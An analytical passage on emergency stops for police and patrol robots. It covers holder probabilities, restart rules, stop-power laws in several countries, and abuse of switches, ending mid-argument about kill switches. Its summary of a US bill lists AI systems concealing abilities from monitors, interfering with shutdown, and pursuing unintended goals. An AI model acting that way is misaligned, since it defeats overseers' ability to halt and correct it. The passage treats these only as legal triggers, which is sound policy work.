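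A regulator has less to lose from stopping a machine but takes longer to do it. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on the 11th, European regulators on the 12th and the United States on the 13th. California suspended Cruise's driverless-taxi permits only after one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian, so the suspension could protect other pedestrians but not that one.

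Everyone listed in the table may have a reason to make the wrong decision, but their reasons differ. The officer may want the man held, while the man wants to get free. If either can stop the robot, it will keep pushing only while both allow it. The people beside the robot should therefore be able to stop that one machine immediately, while the supervisor, the maker and the regulator need ways to stop several.

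The authority to stop a robot is of little use without a working control. Perez uses the term "liability sponge" for a human who absorbs the blame for an automated system without being able to control it. An operator responsible for 20 robots who can watch only one at a time could easily become a liability sponge.

### The escalator at Davis station

A stop that everyone has the authority to use can still fail, as an escalator death near Boston shows. A 40-year-old carpenter fell on the escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, and his clothing caught in the steps. La Opinión's *Hombre murió atrapado en una escalera mecánica en Boston* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people walked past as he struggled to free himself, and that one watched for a few seconds before leaving.

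Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026) describes some riders trying to help by pulling at his legs, and gives the time of his fall as 4:58. According to Perez, a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, about 23 minutes later. Nobody has established why the riders didn't press the button. They may not have noticed it, or may have thought that only staff could use it.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that anyone can press the red buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider ahead of the woman pressed it and that the woman hurt her hand. Axios (2026) adds that she went to hospital. The campaign may have helped, but so may having another rider a few steps away, and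 one incident isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

People are not always so passive. Perez cites research on security camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a bystander who wants to stop a robot also has to find the button. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note the position of the stop buttons, at the top and bottom, as they approach. Nobody will do this for a robot that comes round a corner, so its button must be obvious at first sight. It should be red, carry the word "STOP" and be in the same place on every model. There should be one on each side, because someone against a wall may be able to reach only one.

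People can mistake a robot's emergency call button for a stop button. In 2019 a woman in Huntington Park, California, saw a fight and repeatedly pressed the emergency alert button on a police patrol robot. The robot told her to step aside and continued on its route, Gizmodo reports, and somebody had to call 911 instead. In the news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the police chief said that the button was not yet connected to his department. A person pinned by the robot would not know that the button was meant to summon help rather than stop the robot. Any large emergency button on a robot should both stop the robot and summon help.

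### A button the suspect can reach

Making a robot's stop button obvious also makes it easier to abuse. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. On trains, one British operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

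Some people have stronger motives than boredom for stopping a police robot. Hiding the stop button would offer limited protection against them, because anyone willing to knock a robot over can disable it without the button. Fortune (2017) reports that police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man who had allegedly knocked over a K5 patrol robot.

A compromise is a public stop that halts the robot's movement but keeps its cameras recording and alerts a supervisor. It should also disable any arm or weapon, since a stationary robot with a net launcher can still hurt somebody. The cameras and radio need a power supply that the stop does not cut. The compromise works for a person pinned by the robot if the robot also releases them, and the supervisor can send an ambulance.

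He also needs to know that somebody has received the alert. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. After seeing little or no response, about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The robot should therefore light a lamp as soon as it stops, and the supervisor should speak to the man through the robot's loudspeaker. A recorded promise of help would be dangerous if nobody had answered the alert.

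A burglar who presses the stop button gains less than he would by cutting all the robot's power. He can walk around the stationary robot, but it has already filmed him and called a supervisor, and putting a bag over its cameras won't undo that. The K5 carries no weapons and mainly observes, so it can do much of its job without moving. Perez notes that it may be impossible to trace who misused an escalator button. A robot's video makes the person easier to trace, and the prospect of a fine may discourage pranks.

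The compromise is weakest in a siege, where stopping an armoured robot could expose officers sheltering behind it. The police could then adopt the rule for trains between stations. The button would alert the operator, who would have, say, two seconds to keep the robot moving. If she did nothing, the robot would stop. This delay would be dangerous on an ordinary patrol, so the officer in charge should have to switch the delay on for each operation, and it should expire automatically.

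Even then, the operator should not be able to keep the robot moving while its bumper is pressing against somebody. A gunman could exploit this rule by throwing himself at the robot to stop it. But without the rule, an operator could crush an injured hostage hidden from view, so it is better to keep the rule and prepare for the possibility that the robot will stop.

### One holder or several

Suppose an officer, a remote operator and a supervisor can each order a stop. When a stop is needed, each has a 10% chance of being unavailable. When no stop is justified, each has a 1% chance of being compromised, perhaps by a bribe or a stolen password, and ordering one anyway. Assume for now that the three are independent.

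If any one of three people may stop the robot, a needed stop fails only when all three are unavailable. If each is independently unavailable with probability 0.1, the probability of that is 0.1³ = 0.001. If each also has a 0.01 probability of stopping the robot wrongly, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03.

If two must agree, a needed stop fails when at least two are unavailable:

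3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A wrongful stop then requires at least two compromised holders:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If all three must agree, a single absence blocks a needed stop, and the probability of at least one absence is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. A wrongful stop requires all three to be compromised, which has probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

| Rule | Missed stops, when one is needed | Wrongful stops, when none is justified |
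|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.0001% |

The two columns can't be compared directly because they cover different occasions. Suppose the robot needs stopping ten times a year, and there are 100 other occasions on which a compromised holder would stop it wrongly. Compared with letting any one holder stop the robot, requiring two to agree would prevent about 2.94 wrongful stops a year but add 0.27 missed ones. Letting any one holder stop it is better if a missed stop does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful one. A missed stop almost certainly does that much more harm if a patrol robot can crush somebody, but for a robot shielding officers from gunfire, a wrongful stop may be as deadly as a missed one.

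The calculation also leaves out delay. If the second holder takes 30 seconds to answer the phone, the man stays pinned for those 30 seconds even if both holders agree.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part. If all three holders use one phone network that is down 2 per cent of the time, the chance of a missed stop under the first rule rises from 0.1 per cent to

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1 per cent

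Adding more holders on the same network cannot bring the chance of a failed stop below 2 per cent, but adding a button on the robot can. Wrongful stops can also have a common cause. If one server checks all three passwords, an intruder who controls it can supply all three approvals, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

People who can decide separately may still make the same mistake. An operator and a supervisor watching the same blocked camera will both miss the man's distress, and a supervisor may trust an operator he trained. At Davis station, if 12 riders had each independently had a 0.3 probability of pressing the button, the chance of none pressing it would have been 0.7¹², or about 1.4 per cent. Either each rider was much less likely to act, or the riders influenced one another. A force can reduce this risk by giving holders different sources of information and telling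 each to act without waiting for the others.

### Restarting

It should be easy to stop a patrol robot and harder to restart it, because a wrongful stop usually just wastes time, while a robot restarted wrongly can crush the man again. By the same arithmetic, the chance of a wrongful restart is 3 per cent if any one of the three holders may restart the robot, and 0.03 per cent if two must agree. Requiring two would mean that absences delay 2.8 per cent of justified restarts, but a delay usually does little harm.

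Carnegie Mellon University's student-built patrol robot has a simple version of a guarded restart. When it reaches a suspected emergency, it stays there and sends live video until an officer clicks "Dismiss". Staying put by default is a good rule, but a click is not enough after a collision. Someone at the scene needs to check around the robot before it moves, because the camera may not show a person lying behind it.

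A stopped robot should not restart just because a timer has run out or nobody has objected. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, set a similar rule for train drivers. A driver who heard a warning detonator on the track had to stop, and if no other signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

How much checking a restart needs depends on why the robot stopped:

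| Reason for the stop | Who must approve the restart | What they must establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Prank or mistake | A guard at the scene | Nobody is touching the robot, and it has no damage |
| Collision with a person | A guard at the scene and a supervisor who was not directing the robot | The person is free and has medical help, the log is safe, and the cause is known |
| Suspected intrusion | A supervisor and a security technician | The intruder has no access, and the robot has new keys |
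| Fault in several robots | The police force and the maker, plus the regulator if it ordered the stop | Every robot has a tested repair |

The last row follows aviation practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration lifted its grounding of the 737 MAX in November 2020, but each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again. The original order had set no end date and had not required the accident investigation to be finished first. Proof of repair is also a better condition for restarting a robot than a deadline, which could pass with the fault still there.

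Each stop also needs to be released separately. If a supervisor has halted a robot remotely and a guard then resets the button on its body, the supervisor's stop should remain in force. Factory maintenance crews do the same when each worker puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch, so that nobody can turn it on until the last worker has finished. If a passer-by stopped the robot, a guard has to release that stop after checking the scene, because the passer-by can't be expected to come back and do it.

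People can also undo a stop without meaning to. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes. Firefighters later responded to a fire in the locomotive and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, which left the air brakes without a supply of air. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. A rescuer who switched off a robot on a ramp could also set it rolling if only its motors were holding it. The robot should therefore have a label with instructions for rescuers on how to secure it.

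Strict restart rules cause trouble when the robot has stopped in a doorway or in front of an ambulance. People at the scene should be able to release the brakes and push it aside without permission. If it is too heavy to push, the officer in charge should have a limited override that moves it very slowly to the nearest clear space, once somebody has checked that nobody is under or behind it. The robot should then stop again and wait for normal approval, and its log should record who moved it.

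## What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, from statutes to company policies, for binding rules on stopping AI systems. He counts a rule if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires makers to build in the ability to halt. Seven instruments have such a rule: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

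Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but not if a robot drives into people. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning about the alteration.

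Perez's count of seven out of forty is a poor guide to the law on robots. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and without them the count is seven out of 27. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that have since come to involve AI, such as vehicle codes. One of these, in Texas, requires the state to suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition, which is a stronger power than most of the forty contain. His list also omits machinery law and local rules on arming police robots.

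### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics included a model licence under which designers should build obvious kill switches into their robots. The resolution also proposed a register of advanced robots and suggested that the most sophisticated might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". None of this was binding, because Parliament could only ask the European Commission to propose a law.

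Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act of 2024, which is binding, makers of high-risk AI systems must let the people overseeing a system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires organisations that use such a system, including police forces, to monitor it. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the national authority.

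If a police robot covered by both articles starts brushing against pedestrians, the officer overseeing it can press the stop button, and the force must then take the robot out of service. But Perez points out that the force judges whether the danger is great enough, and a force that has just spent a lot of money on the robot may be slow to recognize the danger. No public authority may press the button. The national authority can require a withdrawal or a recall, which may include disabling the robot. The deadline for complying can be as long as 15 working days.

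The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the maker of a walking humanoid has to choose one with only voluntary standards as guidance. Perez found that none of the forty instruments sets out the order of steps in a stop or fully explains when a system may run again.

A recital in the Act calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", which comes close to describing a restraint collar. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but create no duties of their own. The Act also doesn't require these constraints to run on separate hardware, so a maker could try to satisfy the recital with software on the robot's main computer.

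A police force can also take on the maker's duties unintentionally. Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, legally becomes its provider. A force that replaced the AI model in its robot might therefore have to guarantee that the stop works, even if it had never seen the robot's wiring. The original maker would still have to give the force information and reasonable technical access.

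### Which police robots count as high-risk

The AI Act classifies a robot as high-risk based on what its AI does, so police use alone is not enough. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including police software that assesses a person's risk of offending or the reliability of evidence, and systems that identify people at a distance by their faces. A patrol robot that matches faces against a watch list would therefore be running a high-risk system, where the law allows such matching at all. A robot heavy enough to crush a person probably would not be running one if it only drives around a car park and sends video to a guard.

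If the face-matching software is the high-risk system, a stop button that switches off only the matching arguably satisfies Article 14, even though the robot can keep driving.

AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as making a machine stop for pedestrians, can also be high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments dated 8 July, greatly weakened this rule for machines. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the Commission may instead add AI requirements to machinery law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that only a few provisions, not including Articles 14 and 26, apply to products that the Act leaves to other legislation.

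The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the Act's stop-button rule does not yet bind any police robot. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that remain directly under the Act. Tech Jack Solutions lists law enforcement among the Annex III uses, whose deadline moved by 16 months. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

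Even after 2027, the Act will not cover AI systems that an organisation uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ordinary policing does not qualify for this exemption. The Act does not apply to a robot that an intelligence service uses only to guard its own secret sites, but it would apply if the service lent the robot to city police for crowd patrols, because the robot would no longer be used exclusively for national security. Bomb disposal is harder to classify, because officers may not know whether a suspicious item is a terrorist's device or lost luggage until the robot has opened it.

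### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is more useful for robots that move around people. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an emergency stop on most machines and adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement.

Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and warns her of dangers that need her attention. She can use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine may accept these commands only if she can see its movement and working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

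The last requirement resembles a heartbeat stop. It makes sense to require that the supervisor can see the machine before she starts it, since somebody may be lying in front of the wheels. Read literally, though, the rule also prevents her from stopping the robot remotely when the camera fails. Makers can avoid this problem by treating a failed camera as a loss of supervision, which already triggers a stop.

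The main gap for police is that the regulation excludes weapons, as well as machines specially designed and built for military or police purposes. It would not normally cover a purpose-built bomb-disposal robot. Spot and the K5 are commercial products with many kinds of customers, so the regulation should cover those sold in Europe, even to police forces. The table shows how both EU laws apply to four robots.

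| Robot | AI Act's stop rules | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot built for police and steered by an officer | Probably not | No |
| Commercial patrol robot without face recognition | Not directly | Yes |
| The same patrol robot with lawful face recognition | Yes, from December 2027, at least for the face-matching software | Yes |
| Robot that an intelligence service uses only for national security | No | Only if nobody designed it specially for police or military use |

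The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds because it covers some of the heaviest robots and any that carry weapons. A supermarket's patrol robot may have to meet stricter stopping rules than a 322 kg police robot. As with the draft ISO standard, a police force can make the rules binding through its purchase contract.

### Emergency shutdown in Korea and Vietnam

Since 2020, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has allowed the head of any central government agency to require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

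But the act doesn't require anyone to build in a shutdown switch. The science minister may only recommend one, so an agency head could order a company to use a switch its robot doesn't have. Perez also doubts that the article would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body is responsible for it. Using the power would take too long to help a man pinned by one robot, but it might help with a faulty update across a whole fleet.

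Korea's newer Framework Act on AI has been in force since January 2026. It lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It also provides for research into how to implement the emergency shutdown from the 2020 article, which suggests the practical details remain unsettled.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is clearer about who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national instrument he surveyed.

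A weakness of the law is that a serious incident generally has to happen before the state can seek to have an AI system suspended. The exception is for systems that were already running when the law took effect. Most of these have 12 months to comply, but in the meantime the state can request their suspension if it finds that they pose a risk of serious harm. This makes it easier to stop an older robot than a new one before it hurts anybody, which the drafters probably did not intend.

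### The American AI Kill Switch Act

No U.S. federal law sets up a system for halting AI that is already running. In June 2026, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a dedicated power. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, valued at cloud-computing prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

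Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

- Somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people died or the damage reached $100 million.
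- The system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then check that it had. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

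A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This procedure favours a quick stop over a company's right to be heard first, which is reasonable after an incident with many deaths. It is harder to justify for a loss-of-control scenario, which requires no injury, so the Secretary could find one in a minor malfunction.

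The bill doesn't mention robots, but its definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously through AI, so a robot could qualify. The thresholds would exclude most robots, since a maker of patrol robots is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power. A police force that only uses such a robot would not be covered, because it doesn't sell access to the system.

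The bill would more likely affect a robot through the company that hosts its AI model. If the model's output made security robots pursue a goal nobody intended, the Secretary could order the host to stop the model, and robots with a well-designed lost-link response would then halt. Robots that ran a smaller model on board would keep operating. So would a robot controlled by a malicious owner, because it would be doing what its operator intended. The Secretary would have to review the definitions every year and could widen them, but would also have to consider the burden on small businesses.

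U.S. congressional records list the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Ted Lieu sponsored it with one colleague, Representative Moran. In early October, Perez said it had been referred to a cybersecurity subcommittee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The table compares the bill with the Korean and Vietnamese provisions.

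| Law | Who may order a stop | Ground | How the owner can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 2020 article | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Refuse for good cause |
| Vietnam, 2026 law | Competent state agencies | Serious incident, or risk of serious harm for older systems | No special procedure in Perez's account |
| US bill, not in force | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |

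Some of the pressure for such laws comes from the industry. In October 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC, speaking about AI in general, that AI companies should have an "emergency brake" to stop or slow AI that escapes control. 곽 (2026), who reported the interview in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun alongside the Cologne robot case, adds that Smith wanted an independent government body to assess new AI technology. Under Microsoft's own Responsible AI Standard of 2022, developers should make sure that overseers understand how to interrupt a system, but Perez notes that the standard doesn't oblige developers to build a way to do so.

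### China's switch for emotions and its robot identity codes

China's binding rules on stopping AI mostly deal with online services. Under measures from 2023, a generative AI provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, and regulators can order the service suspended if the provider refuses to correct the problem. Measures on human-like AI, in force since July 2026, require a provider to limit or stop its service when it discovers a major security threat. Perez classifies both as rules about services, because neither provides a way to stop the AI system itself.

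In December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) describes the standard's best-known feature, a control that turns off the robot's emotional mode, the behaviour that makes it seem affectionate or attached to its user. The control is not a kill switch, because it would not stop the robot's arms or legs.

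The proposal responds to a different danger, that people will become dependent on machines that simulate feelings. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), a state-media report, says robots would also have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are on, and users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. The contact rule is relevant to the Cologne allegation, but it is written for the robot's user, not for a stranger in the street who has agreed to nothing and may have no way to refuse.

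The standard is one of nine the ministry plans for humanoids. A rule on stopping the robot's movement would fit better in the separate standard on mechanical safety. None of the nine is close to becoming law. According to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026), the ministry asked for comments only on whether to start drafting, and each draft would then be due within 18 months. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are among the main drafters, which should make the rules practical but gives companies a say in how strict they are.

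Under the proposal, each robot would also have a unique identifier that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible. China has already begun issuing such codes. World Journal's *中國2.8萬台機器人拿到身分證 出事能迅速追溯責任* reports that each has 29 digits: two for the country, four for the manufacturer, six for the product model and 17 for the individual robot. Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026) reports that more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies had one by May 2026.

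An identity code could help people work out which robots to stop, although it can't stop a robot itself. If a humanoid malfunctioned at a road junction, an officer who could read its code would know which company to call, and the company could find every other robot of the same model. This requires the code to be visible on the robot's body and someone to be available to take the officer's call.

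The code is less useful for assigning blame, because it identifies the robot and not the person steering it. In Cologne and Macau, the open question was who was steering, which only a log of commands can establish. Another planned Chinese standard covers data recording, and it could solve this problem if it requires robots to record who gave each command.

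## Abuse by the switch's lawful holders, and the case for limiting police robots instead

People with the legal power to stop a police robot could abuse it. A maker could halt a police force's robots to win a dispute over an unpaid bill, a government could ground drones that are filming its officers, and an officer could press the stop button because the robot's camera is pointing at him. Passwords and encryption don't prevent this, because each of them is entitled to give the order. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that whoever holds the power will use it to prevent harm.

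### Tractors, trains, buses and missing recordings

The closest precedents come from other machines. In 2022 Russian forces took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. A local contact told CNN that the combine harvesters would not start there because somebody had locked them remotely. Few people objected, since the machines were stolen, but the same lock would work on the machine of a farmer who was behind on payments. A maker could also lock a patrol robot if the robot depends on the maker's servers. Unlike a harvester locked in a shed, a robot locked in the middle of a road junction might endanger people.

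In Poland, several regional trains built by Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop called in security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who said in 2023 that they had found hidden code that immobilised trains after a stay at rival workshops. Newag denied responsibility and sued. If the researchers are right, this is the most worrying precedent for a police force, because a robot could stop in the same way after an outside mechanic changed its battery. The stop would look like a fault, since nobody would have sent a command.

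In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a Chinese-made Yutong bus and found that the maker could access its battery and power controls over the mobile network. In theory the maker could have stopped the bus, though not steered it, but Ruter reported no misuse. The Unitree G1 humanoid also sends data to outside servers, but that doesn't prove it can receive a stop command. A buyer would have to test for that separately, as Ruter did with the bus.

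Governments have already used safety powers to keep cameras away. During the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, the US aviation regulator closed more than 37 square miles of airspace at the request of the police. The stated reason was safety, but in recordings that the Associated Press later obtained, officials acknowledged that the aim was to keep news helicopters out. Pilots could have disobeyed and argued about it in court, but the owner of a drone whose software enforces an official no-fly map does not have that choice.

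An officer who dislikes being filmed could use the switch to stop a robot from recording, and the best precedent for this is from Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2014 that about half of the roughly 80 patrol cars in one police division were missing antennas that helped record officers' voices. Commanders didn't try to find out who had removed them, but made officers confirm at the start and end of each shift that the antennas were in place. Disabling a robot would be easier to excuse than removing an antenna, which has no innocent purpose, because an officer who presses an emergency stop can say that he feared a collision.

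### Testing the safeguards

The table applies five common safeguards to these three kinds of abuse.

| Safeguard | Maker halts a fleet over a bill | Government grounds drones at a protest | Officer stops a robot that is filming him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the holder can't alter | Proves who sent the order, but may miss a hidden lock | Proves the time and the area | Proves that he pressed the button, not why |
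| Reasons given afterwards | Maker can claim a safety fault | Government can cite air safety | Officer can cite a near miss |
| Independent review | Works if the reviewer can read the software | Works, but after the protest | Works if other footage survives |
| Time limit | Gets the fleet back | Too slow for a single evening | Little use, since seconds matter |
| Compensation | Deters if it exceeds the maker's gain | Can't replace lost footage | Can't replace lost footage |

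A log is hard to alter if each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, because changing one entry breaks every code that follows. Somebody who controls the whole log could still recompute all the codes, so the robot should send the latest one to an outside body, such as an auditor, every few minutes. The logging unit also needs its own battery, or the stop will end the log too. A log can't replace the footage lost if the stop turns off the camera, which is another reason for a stop that leaves the camera running.

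San Francisco's experience shows that justification and review can be weak when they happen only once a year. California law AB 481 requires police to get their elected governing body's approval for military equipment, including ground robots and drones, and to report on it annually. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 17 ground robots. Officers used small "ThrowBots" seven times to locate suspects, and used the other robots only in training. The department received no complaints about the robots, and its own audits found no violations. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2026), the city's legislature, approved the report on 30 June and authorised continued use of the equipment.

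The robot entry in the report for 2025 takes up less than a page and gives totals, so it would not show that an officer had halted a robot for half a minute. Elsewhere the report states that officers did not use submachine guns "in 2024", which suggests that somebody copied old text. According to the local news site 48 Hills (2024), a city supervisor complained that the required disclosure didn't happen at all in 2023. To catch abuse, a reviewer outside the police would need the log and video of each robot stop within days.

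Time limits are a better safeguard against long shutdowns than short ones. If government orders to ground drones had lapsed after 24 hours unless a judge renewed them, officials would have had to defend the 12-day Ferguson restriction to a judge repeatedly, but they could still have kept cameras away on the first night. When a shutdown order expires, the robot should stay off until its owner decides to restart it.

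Compensation needs to be more than the owner's costs. If a maker halts 15 patrol robots for ten days, and the owner hires guards to replace them for 12 hours a day at $30 an hour, the guards cost

15 × 10 × 12 × $30 = $54,000

A maker trying to collect a disputed $500,000 would readily pay that. A contract could set a penalty several times higher for stops made in bad faith. It should set no penalty for an honest mistake, or the maker will hesitate to stop the robots when a faulty update makes them dangerous. Sharing the power to stop a fleet among several holders also makes abuse harder.

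### The Dallas killing

These safeguards all concern misuse of the stop function. But the best-known disputes about police robots were about what police may do with robots under their control.

On 7 July 2016 a gunman opened fire on police officers in downtown Dallas, near the end of a protest march, and killed five of them. Police cornered him in a college building and negotiated at length, but he refused to surrender. They then attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated the charge, killing him. Police had never killed a suspect with a robot before, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022). A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

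A kill switch would have changed nothing, because the people who decided to use the bomb would also have held the switch. Even an outsider with a remote stop might have failed, because halting the robot's motors doesn't disarm an explosive with its own detonator. The stop would have worked only before the robot was within range of the target.

Stanley did not condemn the killing outright when he wrote about it for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) five months later. He argued that the constitutional test is generally the same whether an officer kills with a gun, a fist or a remote-controlled robot. The person must pose an imminent threat, and lethal force must be a reasonable last resort. A weapon may fail that test if it causes extreme suffering or is so unreliable that it is likely to hurt bystanders.

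Stanley worried mainly about overuse. Robots make force easier and less risky for officers, and an officer watching through a camera has a poorer sense of the scene. He expected overuse to be worse with tear gas and Tasers, because police see less at stake and may use them in confused situations such as riots. He also reported that vendors were citing Dallas to sell robots designed to kill. The record on lethal force since then has been better than he feared. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press report, found that American police had rarely used robots to confront or kill suspects.

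### San Francisco's approval and reversal

San Francisco's police had owned robots for years without a written rule on using force with them. California's AB 481 required the department to write one. The department's first draft did not say how officers could use the robots, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, which gives the view of campaigners against the policy. After objections, the department offered a compromise that named the senior officers who could authorise deadly force.

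On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022) says the department had no armed robots and no plans to fit robots with guns. In extreme circumstances, a robot could carry an explosive charge to breach a building and "incapacitate or disorient" a dangerous person inside. Only the police chief or one of two named deputies could approve this. The department's rules classed such a charge as intermediate force, or as the next level up if it seriously injured or killed somebody.

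The police argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that officers needed a last resort. Critics replied that a robot would not have been a safe or effective response to the Las Vegas massacre, which the police had cited as an example. They also pointed out that San Francisco police had killed Black people at 9.7 times the rate of white people between 2013 and 2021, and argued that killing from a distance would make this worse. The disparity is a good reason for caution about any new weapon, though it doesn't show that robots would widen it.

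Dozens of protesters gathered outside City Hall on 5 December, joined by the three supervisors who had voted no. The policy needed a second vote, and on 6 December the board reversed itself. Supervisor Gordon Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Fortune reports a unanimous vote, while ACLU of Northern California reports that five supervisors switched sides and the ban passed 8 to 3. Both may be right if the board first voted on the ban and then on the whole equipment policy.

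The board banned deadly force by robot "for now" and sent the question back to a committee, so a later board could allow it. Police could still send robots to inspect dangerous scenes and remove bombs. Oakland's police had wanted robots with shotguns, but they also backed down and chose pepper spray.

As in Dallas, trained officers would have controlled the robots in San Francisco's proposal remotely. Supporters treated human control as a reason for approval. Opponents objected to what the police might do with that control, and a stop button could not have resolved their objection.

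### Does a kill switch make dangerous robots look acceptable?

Some opponents of police robots could go further and argue that a kill switch does harm by reassuring people. The argument has four premises:

1. Officials who approve robots are more likely to say yes if a robot has a kill switch.
2. The switch prevents less harm than they think, because it does nothing about an officer who uses the robot wrongly on purpose.
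3. They therefore approve some robots that they would otherwise have refused.
4. The extra robots cause more harm than the switch prevents in all the others.

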